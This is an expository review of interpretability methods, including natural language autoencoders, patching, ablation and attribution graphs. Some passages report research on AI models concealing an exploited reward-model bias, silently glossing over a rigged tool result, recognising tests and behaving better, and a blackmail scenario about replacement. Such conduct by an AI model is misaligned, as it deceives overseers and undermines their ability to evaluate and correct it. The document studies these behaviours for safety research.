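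In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reversed individual claims in the descriptions from an NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and detected a clear effect on the reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. The 2 per cent is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. But paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it, which suggests that most of the score comes from the general gist. An FVE of 0.7 is therefore very weak evidence of how many of the sentences are true.

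### Editing a rhyme

Since the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can also edit a description and see how the edit affects the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, and the model usually ended that line with "rabbit".

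They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into vectors, and they subtracted the original's vector from the edited version's to get a direction from "rabbit" towards "mouse". They added this direction to the model's activation at the line break, a technique called steering. When they added enough of it, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, in about equal numbers. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

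The direction might have worked by making the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment reduces this worry. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a reward formula that favoured even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, even though the edit did not name any number. They acknowledge that the behaviour is brittle and that they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

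Šekrst and Geld accept that the state in this experiment is causally connected to the choice, but they don't accept that the experiment shows the state is a belief about rewards. The steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. Steering could affect a representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards a particular output, in the same way.

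The rhyme experiment also depended on where the researchers intervened. Replacing the whole activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read the layer where earlier work had found the planning. The plan in Opus may be at a different layer or spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may have been too imprecise.

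### From an unexpected Russian reply to faulty training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended with a reply in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the user's first language was "really" Russian, well before any obvious clue. The prompt later mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. In all five transcripts they examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

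This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the responses untranslated. They searched the data and found examples of this.

The discovery is good evidence that the NLA had picked up something real, because the search did not rely on the verbalizer or the reconstructor. It also helps explain why the pattern exists, which a trace alone can't do. In the faulty examples, guessing the original language from faint clues in the English would have reduced the model's prediction error, so training would have favored such a representation. However, the discovery doesn't settle what the representation stands for. Either "this user is a Russian speaker" or "the reply will be in Russian" would have helped on the faulty data and could have led the verbalizer to write about Russian.

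### Confabulation, and repetition as evidence

NLA descriptions often contain false details, which researchers call *confabulations*. For example, an NLA described a text about Korean historical records as citing a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text did not cite. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract checkable claims from such descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and the false claims were usually still related to the subject. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

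Repetition was a more practical guide to whether a claim was true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. True claims recurred more often than false ones.

This happens partly because the model copies information between positions. If a text concerns a Korean dynasty, attention carries that information to many positions, and the verbalizer can describe it at each one. A king that the verbalizer made up has no such source, so it has to make him up again each time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the verbalizer mentions a true theme at 60 per cent of positions and a particular false detail at 10 per cent. One mention is then 6 times as likely if the claim is true, and mentions at three chosen positions are 6³, or 216, times as likely if the errors are independent. But neighbouring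 activations are similar and the same verbalizer reads them all, so it may well make the same mistake three times, and the real figure must be lower.

Some states are brief, so a rule that required repetition would also tend to discard true readings. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) applied NLAs to models trained to conceal a secret word. The descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else.

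Where a claim appears in an NLA's descriptions can matter as much as how often it appears. In one test, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool returned anything and used that answer later. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph, which estimates how strongly SAE features influence an output, confirmed that the model had calculated the answer early.

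Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce confabulation by adding a short final phase of training in which a language model judge rewarded claims that matched the text and penalised those that contradicted it. Accuracy rose, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The method is limited because the judge neither rewards nor penalises claims it can't check, including claims about the model's inner state.

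### Does the verbalizer describe the target or itself?

An accurate description may not tell us anything new, because the verbalizer might recover the input text from the activation and comment on that, or answer from its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested earlier verbalizers for both possibilities. They use *privileged* to describe information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

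The researchers first used questions from existing benchmarks, such as which currency a country uses. A decoder trained on the LatentQA data answered from the target model's activations, while an ordinary copy of the target model received only the input text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, both averaged 64 per cent correct. With the similar-sized Ministral, the decoder scored 61 per cent and the text-only model 68. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate on most of the tasks. These benchmarks therefore can't show that a decoder conveys anything beyond the input.

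For a harder test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on biographies of people who do not exist. The prompts contained only a person's name, so any other facts had to come from the target's weights. In the first version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, and the decoder identified a person's country 72 per cent of the time. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and the decoder's accuracy fell to 3 per cent. Its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In the third, the researchers invented the facts as well as the people, including the names of the foods and countries, and the decoder got nothing right.

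They also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The verbalizer then answered correctly between 12 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Lucky guesses could account for part of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the target's activations could not have supplied the facts.

These results are a serious warning about verbalizers in general, though the tests were demanding. A decoder that was never trained on the name of an invented food would have to spell it out from the activations. The target's activations may also not have contained the facts in a readable form at that point. In a related experiment where the verbalizer had also learned the invented facts, a linear probe on the target's activations did no better than the verbalizer. With more varied training, Karvonen and colleagues got better results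 on their own version of the shuffled biographies. Their activation oracles answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly for open models (about 5 per cent without training) and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. Verbalizers can therefore read some knowledge that exists only in a target's weights, but not reliably.

One test of NLAs is an auditing game. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to discover the common motive behind odd behaviours such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

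The motive was not in the prompts, so the NLA was doing more than restating the input. But its verbalizer had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had the relevant knowledge in its own weights, which is the possibility that Li and colleagues raised. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find out what a model knows, but it matters a great deal for a claim that a particular activation contained the motive. Another result suggests that the activation contributed to the answer. NLAs that read a later layer did not mention reward models, and earlier work had also failed to find the relevant features at later layers. If the verbalizer's weights alone had supplied the answer, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

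Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs add anything to the text itself. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer, and gave it either the document or NLA descriptions of its own activations as it read the document. Across 32 ways of phrasing the question, Qwen was almost always more accurate with the descriptions, so the NLA brought out information that Qwen could not state when asked directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the evidence was in the documents, and the information was privileged only in the sense that Qwen itself could not report it.

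### Did the influence change the answer?

An auditor usually wants to know why a model gave an answer. If a user states an opinion and the model agrees, the text alone doesn't show whether the model would have given the same answer without the opinion. An NLA description that mentions both the opinion and the answer doesn't show this either.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Jai Sood tested the distinction by asking models each question with and without an influence, such as a stated preference or a claim about what most people chose. Sood counted a model as swayed if its answer changed in the direction of the influence. A simple classifier then used the words of the NLA's description to predict the direction of the influence, the model's answer, and whether the model was swayed. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random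 negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the influence was a fictional person's stated preference on a survey question, the classifier scored 0.814 on the direction of the influence and predicted the model's answer almost perfectly. It scored only 0.601 on whether the model was swayed, slightly below a classifier given only the model's answer.

The activations contained more information than the descriptions did. When the influence was a claim about what most people chose, a linear probe on the same activations scored 0.859 at identifying whether the answer had changed, while the descriptions scored 0.577. The probe had the advantage of being trained on exactly this question, and it may have detected that the model had no firm view to begin with. For the stated preference, the probe scored 0.683, and its lead over the descriptions was much smaller. The descriptions scored much higher on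 another dataset, from 0.829 to 0.920, but that dataset had only 32 distinct claims, and Sood suspects it was easier.

Sood also added to each description a sentence saying whether the influence had worked. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one, which suggests that training never rewarded the verbalizer for including this fact.

Bazzani and Mossing reached a similar result by another method. They gave Qwen a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked, and used NLA descriptions to judge whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the NLA made much difference after the first 100 training steps. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Sood's probe results cast doubt on this as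 a general explanation, although Sood studied different models and influences.

The same weakness appears in ordinary conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) collected unexpected behaviours and tested which prompt edits removed them. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misdescribed the output of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict, from the transcript, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Access to NLAs, activation oracles or SAEs did not improve its predictions. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect.

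An NLA can suggest what a model represents, but it rarely shows whether that representation affected the model's behaviour. In these experiments, researchers could at least check by removing the influence and running the model again.

### Reading a suspicion that nobody can observe

No such check exists for *evaluation awareness*, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. This suspicion is a problem for safety testing because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes voice the suspicion, but they may also represent it without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it chose not to blackmail him. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed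 to manipulate me".

To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the 50 NLA descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if even one description indicated a test. On 186 descriptions that two of the researchers graded by hand, the language model's grades matched theirs 97 per cent of the time. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, though the tested model's responses there never mentioned any suspicion. The figure was 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 per cent on real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data.

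The agreement between graders shows only that they read the descriptions alike. To check whether the descriptions track the model's suspicion, the researchers changed things that should raise or lower it:

- They compared tests with real use. Measured awareness was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations. In a set of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
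- They steered the model towards or away from awareness, using the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was undergoing testing and on a matched control. Measured awareness rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations where they tried both directions.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A formal chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

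This is a sensible way to validate a measurement when the true value is unobservable, and three results that agree are better than one. But other states could produce the same pattern. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. This objection is strong against the comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts, because both change how artificial the input looks. It seems weaker against the steering, which left the prompts alone and used a direction derived from a statement about testing. However, steering adds that content to the activations, so it mainly shows that the NLA can detect the idea of a test once it is there. It doesn't show that the model already suspected a test before the steering.

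The percentages also depend on the number of tokens in the sample. If each token's description independently had a 0.6 per cent chance of indicating a test, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would flag about 26 per cent of transcripts (1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26), and sampling 100 would flag about 45 per cent. Real tokens are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how much the choice of 50 matters.

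The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged, apparently because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand seldom included the relevant passage. Even the descriptions of tokens next to such a passage did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how often or how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

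## Testing whether a recorded pattern causes the behaviour

Researchers test whether a model's output depends on an activation by changing the activation, running the rest of the network, and comparing the output with that of an unmodified run. The result depends on what they replace the activation with and what they measure.

### Ablation with zeros, means and resampled values

An *ablation* overwrites the output of a component, such as an attention head. Suppose one entry of a head's output is 11 for plural subjects and 9 for singular ones, and the two are equally common. *Zero ablation* replaces the entry with 0. This erases the information about whether the subject is plural, but it also removes a constant 10 that later layers may rely on for reasons unrelated to grammar. *Mean ablation* replaces the entry with its average over many inputs, here 10, so it erases only that information.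 *Resample ablation* replaces the entry with its value from a run on another input. If the original subject is plural and the other input's subject is singular, the entry changes from 11 to 9, and later layers receive wrong information instead of none.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider replacing an activation with its mean slightly more principled than replacing it with zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for SAE features, which are zero when absent. But a mean can also be a value the network never produces. For example, if two neurons encode the hour as a point on a circle, their average over the day is the centre, which represents no hour. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023),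 Chan and colleagues argued for resampling because zeros and means both take a model too far from activations it could have. A resampled value has occurred in some run, though perhaps never alongside the other activations in the current one.

### Patching in both directions

*Activation patching* uses two prompts that differ in one way, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the other prompt, replace one activation with its saved value from the first run, and record how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change.

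The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, the Louvre prompt picks out components that process the landmark, while an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would pick out those that identify the language. A component that responds the same way to both prompts won't show up, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

The Colosseum prompt is the clean prompt, and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. *Noising* copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the model needs the original activation to keep answering "Rome". *Denoising* copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the answer "Rome".

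Researchers often express the result of denoising as a recovery score:

score = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted),

where D is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. The score can be confusing without the underlying logits. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it on a network that recognises top quarks from the particles they decay into. Their corrupted inputs happened to look slightly more like top quarks than the clean ones, which made the denominator negative. A patch that pushed the network towards "top quark" therefore got a negative score.

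### Steering

Steering, the technique that turned "rabbit" into "mouse", adds a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction can also come from a probe or an SAE feature. Researchers measure how the output changes as α grows, and ideally compare this with the effect of a random direction of the same length. Unlike patching, steering can produce an activation that occurs in no real run.

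### Direct and total effects

A change to one component can affect the output through several paths. Its *total effect* is the change in the output when all later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream. Its *direct effect* is the change in the output when later components keep their original outputs, so that only the changed component's addition to the stream differs.

Suppose a head adds 2 to the lead of "Rome" over "Paris", and a later MLP adds another 1 in response to the head's output. Removing the head has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 3. Now suppose that, instead of the MLP, there is a backup component that restores 1.4 of the lead when the head is removed. The direct effect is still 2 but the total effect is only 0.6, so a head can have a large direct effect even when its total effect is small.

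*Path patching* gives more detail by sending the altered value to only one later component while all the others receive the original. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to tell whether a component affects the output only through a later component, or affects it directly while the later component amplifies the signal. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these two cases.

The terms vary between papers. Mueller calls the result of an ordinary patch an *indirect effect*, because the component lies between the input and the output. Rai and Ganguly call their recovery score a direct effect, although their experiment appears to let later layers change in response.

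### When removing a component changes nothing

An example with two components, A and B, shows why a single ablation can mislead. Each component has the value 1 when present and 0 when removed. The table gives the output for two ways of combining them.

| A | B | min(1, A+B) | min(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the output is min(1, A+B) and A and B are each 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, while removing both takes it to 0. In a run that has neither, restoring either one returns the output to 1. Removing one component at a time (noising) would therefore miss both, while restoring one at a time (denoising) would identify both.

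With min(A, B), the results reverse. Removing either component takes the output to 0, so noising finds both. Restoring only one component to a run that has neither leaves the output at 0, so denoising finds neither. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same two structures as an OR gate and an AND gate.

A component can therefore be in use even if removing it has no effect. In the OR gate, A and B are the only source of the output, yet ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Mueller compares this to a philosophers' example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. Mueller recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, as well as removing them where they are active.

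Mueller thought in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous causes of this kind in a large language model, and expected most components to make separate contributions that add up. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such causes in GPT-2 small. Their main task used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They classified a connection between components as part of an OR gate if it mattered only under denoising, as part of an AND gate if it mattered only under noising, and as additive if it mattered under both.

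Removing a single connection into an OR gate had little effect, but this is weak confirmation because those connections were selected largely for that property. The OR gates almost exclusively joined components with the same function, while the AND gates typically joined components with different functions. This is more informative, since it is what we would expect if the components joined by OR gates are real duplicates. The study doesn't show how common OR gates are, because the proportions depended on the search method.

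### Shapley values

A component's *Shapley value* is the average amount it adds to the output over every order in which the components could be added. For min(1, A+B), whichever component is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each component comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2, or one half.

For min(A, B), A contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its average contribution is again one half. Shapley values therefore give credit to components that single ablations miss, but they are the same whether A and B are interchangeable or both necessary.

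*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) proposes taking the minimum of a component's contribution over the orders in which components are added, instead of the average, to identify components that add nothing once the others are present. This works for min(1, A+B), where A's minimum is 0 and B can replace it. But A's minimum is also 0 for min(A, B), where the output is 0 without A. The method assumes that a component that adds nothing to one set of components will also add nothing to any larger set containing it, and min(A, B) violates this assumption. It would be safer to report what A adds when added first and when added last, which is 1 and 0 for min(1, A+B) but 0 and 1 for min(A, B).

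Exact Shapley values also become expensive quickly. Two components have four combinations, but 20 components have more than a million.

### Removing several components together

Another way to look for redundancy, which takes less computation, is to remove small groups of components and compare the joint effect with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applies this method to Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene-activity data from about 100 million single cells. Its tokens are genes instead of words.

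Kendiukhov chose eight groups of three SAE features, with one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven groups, all three features belonged to the same biological pathway, such as cell division. For every combination within a group, Kendiukhov set the features to zero in 200 cells and measured how far features in layer 17 shifted, in standard deviations. If d_A is the shift after removing A, and d_ABC the shift after removing all three, the ratio is

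R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|).

The ratio divides the effect of removing several features together by the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so a ratio of 1 means that the effects add up. Kendiukhov found an average of about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same pathway. At those ratios, if removing each feature alone shifted a target by 1, removing a pair would shift it by about 1.48 and removing all three by about 1.77.

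Kendiukhov interprets these figures as redundancy that deepens as more features are removed, and concludes that the model has no gates that need several of these features at once. The two-component examples make both claims doubtful. With min(A, B), removing either component has an effect of 1, and so does removing both, so the ratio is 1/2. A gate that needs both components therefore scores as redundant. With min(1, A+B), removing either component alone has no effect, while removing both has an effect of 1. The ratio then has a zero denominator, and Kendiukhov's definition counts the pair as more than additive, the opposite of redundant. Only 7 of 5,000 measured cases were more than additive. The study is therefore better evidence that these features rarely replace one another completely than that the model is massively redundant.

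A ratio below 1 could also arise if the features form a chain. If the layer 0 feature affects the output mainly by activating the layer 5 feature, then removing both has little more effect than removing one.

The fall from 0.74 to 0.59 also does not show that redundancy deepens. Suppose three features have separate effects of 1, and each pair has a joint effect of 1.48. The overlap within each pair is then 0.52. If these pairwise overlaps were the only interaction when all three features were removed, the joint effect would be 3 − 3 × 0.52 = 1.44, and the ratio would be 1.44 / 3 = 0.48. The measured ratio of 0.59 is higher than the pairs alone would predict.

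*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a companion study, also infers redundancy in Geneformer, but from ablations that had no effect. Masking attention heads, destroying attention patterns and ablating MLPs all left the model's predictions about gene perturbations intact. However, the result would be the same if those components had nothing to do with the predictions. Showing redundancy would also require finding a larger group of components whose removal makes the predictions worse.

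### Interventions that break the model or promote a word

An intervention can produce the expected number for the wrong reason. In the earlier example, "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 logits in the clean run and trails by 4 in the corrupted run. A patch that destroys all the model's information about landmarks might leave the two words level. D is then 0 and the recovery score is 4/8, so the patch appears to have restored half of that information. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer separately. If "Rome" has not become more likely, the patch has only made "Paris" less likely.

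Strong steering can do similar damage, which would count as a success in an experiment that only measures how often an unwanted answer disappears. The comparison with a random direction helps detect this damage, as does checking that the model still handles unrelated text.

Steering can also work by directly promoting a word, as it might have done with "mouse". If each unit of v raises the logit of "Rome" by 0.5 through the unembedding matrix, steering at a strength of 8 raises it by 4, even if no component that deals with landmarks responds. Researchers can measure this direct effect by holding later components fixed. If it accounts for the whole change, they learn little from the experiment about how the model uses the direction.

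Kendiukhov's steering experiments may have this problem. All 14 features tested were more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. When Kendiukhov amplified them fivefold in immature cells, the three features in layer 17 moved the output towards maturity in every cell. Kendiukhov concludes that late layers drive cells towards maturity. But layer 17 is the last layer, so these features may only raise the outputs for genes that are typical of mature cells. Amplifying the four features in layer 11 moved the output away from maturity in most cells, even though they were also more active in mature cells, so the correlation was a poor guide to their effect. All the shifts were tiny, at about 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale based on cosine similarity.

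### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching a whole component replaces everything it carries. To isolate one property, researchers often patch along a single direction instead, shifting one activation along that direction until it extends as far as the other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

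Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is always x, and only the third value carries the input to it. The first value doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect it if it weren't always 0.

We now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two values, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1) have components 5/√2 and 1/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0), and the activation becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the input. But the patch didn't change the third value. The difference in the first value, which doesn't affect the output, led the patch to activate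 the second value, which is normally dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that appeared to represent which name came first. Patching along the best direction cut the correct name's lead by 46.7 per cent on average, while patching the entire MLP increased the lead by 8 per cent. A large effect from patching part of a component is suspicious when patching the whole component has no effect in the same direction.

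They then removed the portion of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, and the cut fell to 13.5 per cent. Such portions are easy to find because the matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it ignores at least three quarters of the dimensions. Patching a direction in the residual stream reversed the lead, cutting it by 140.7 per cent, and still cut it by 127.5 per cent after the same correction.

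In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They argue that the correction would also rule out the third hidden value in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The correction changes that value's direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and their patch along the corrected direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

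That figure depends on leaving the corrected direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the usual patching formula requires, gives an output of 5. The corrected version of the illusory direction points the same way, so it also gives 5 when rescaled. The small network therefore can't show whether the correction separates real directions from illusory ones.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch in the MLP changed which name the model scored higher in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that this measure is too strict, since several components share the signal and one can matter without reversing the answer on its own. This seems right, and the contrast between the direction and the whole MLP doesn't depend on how often the answer flips. But Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the small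 network are partly arbitrary. Rotating the three hidden values gives an equivalent network in which the illusory direction is the one that carries the signal. A comparable rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which they consider implausible.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) later extended the concern to other interventions, finding that a wide range of methods often push activations outside their natural distribution. In constructed examples, the altered activations triggered hidden pathways while the output still appeared to confirm the researchers' hypothesis. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) therefore checks how far a patched activation has strayed from normal ones.

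An unnatural activation is a reason to doubt a patch's result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong. In the small network, the illusory patch produces (3, 2, 1), and patching the third value alone produces (1, 0, 5). No input could produce either activation, yet the second patch correctly identifies the route.

### How strong a conclusion each test supports

Even a clean result supports less than the words "necessary" and "sufficient" suggest. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but only because its clean activation already reflects the head's copying. Noising shows that the head is also needed.

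| Test | What a clear effect supports | What a lack of effect leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating or noising one component | The model needs the original activation to keep its answer | Another component may cover for the loss |
| Denoising one component | The activation is enough to restore the answer, together with the earlier work it reflects | The component may need a partner |
| Joint ablation | The answer needs something in the group | Components outside the group may cover for it |
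| Patching along a direction | The direction can control the answer, perhaps by an abnormal route | The model may hold the information elsewhere too |
| Steering | The network can respond to the direction | The strength, layer or position may be wrong |

These conclusions apply only to the prompts in the experiment. If researchers patch between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", they will find components that distinguish the two people but miss those that make the model answer with a country. To confirm a proposed circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing everything outside it with activations from prompts that vary in every relevant respect. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is enough to produce it on those prompts. It may still contain unnecessary parts, and a different circuit might pass the same test.

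## Tracing pathways when several explanations fit

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. They need two contrasting prompts to find a circuit by patching, but only one to build an *attribution graph*, which traces an answer back through the features that were active when the model produced it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used them to study Claude Haiku 3.5 in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Almost every prompt in the companion paper had several parallel paths to the answer, which are an obvious place to look for redundancy.

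### Building an attribution graph

The MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing, because thousands of neurons act at once and each applies a non-linear function. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace them with a *transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. In their *cross-layer* version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to rebuild the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

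ŷ_ℓ = D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + … + D_ℓa_ℓ

Here a₁ lists the activations of the features that read layer 1, and D₁ contains what each feature adds to the MLP output at layer ℓ. The training objective has the same two parts as an SAE's.

The result is only a rough copy of the model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. So the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's, and add that difference back as a constant, called an *error node*. They also fix the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the stream, at their values from this run.

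With those parts fixed, the input to each feature is a sum. An earlier feature with activation a contributes a × w to a later one, where w adds up every route between them through the stream and the fixed attention heads. Suppose one earlier feature has activation 3 and weight 0.4, another has activation 2 and weight −0.25, and an error node contributes 0.3. The later feature receives 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.0, and it fires if this sum exceeds its threshold. These contributions are the edges of the graph.

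Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers estimate how much each node influences the answer along all paths and delete the least influential nodes. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. They then manually group features with similar roles, a step that *ADAG* (2026) automates.

The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. It may still work differently inside. To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as predicted. Across pairs of features, predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of an ablation. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change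 and much worse many layers later. The check isn't fully independent of the graph, because they kept the attention weights fixed in both. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

### Two paths that add 36 and 59

When Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "36+59=" with 95, one path in the graph approximates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed into a feature for a sum near 92. Another path determines the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a "lookup table" feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5.

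Neither path could produce the answer alone. If "near 92" means anything from 88 to 97, the first path leaves ten candidates. The second fits both 85 and 95. Only 95 satisfies both paths, so the parallel paths aren't copies of each other.

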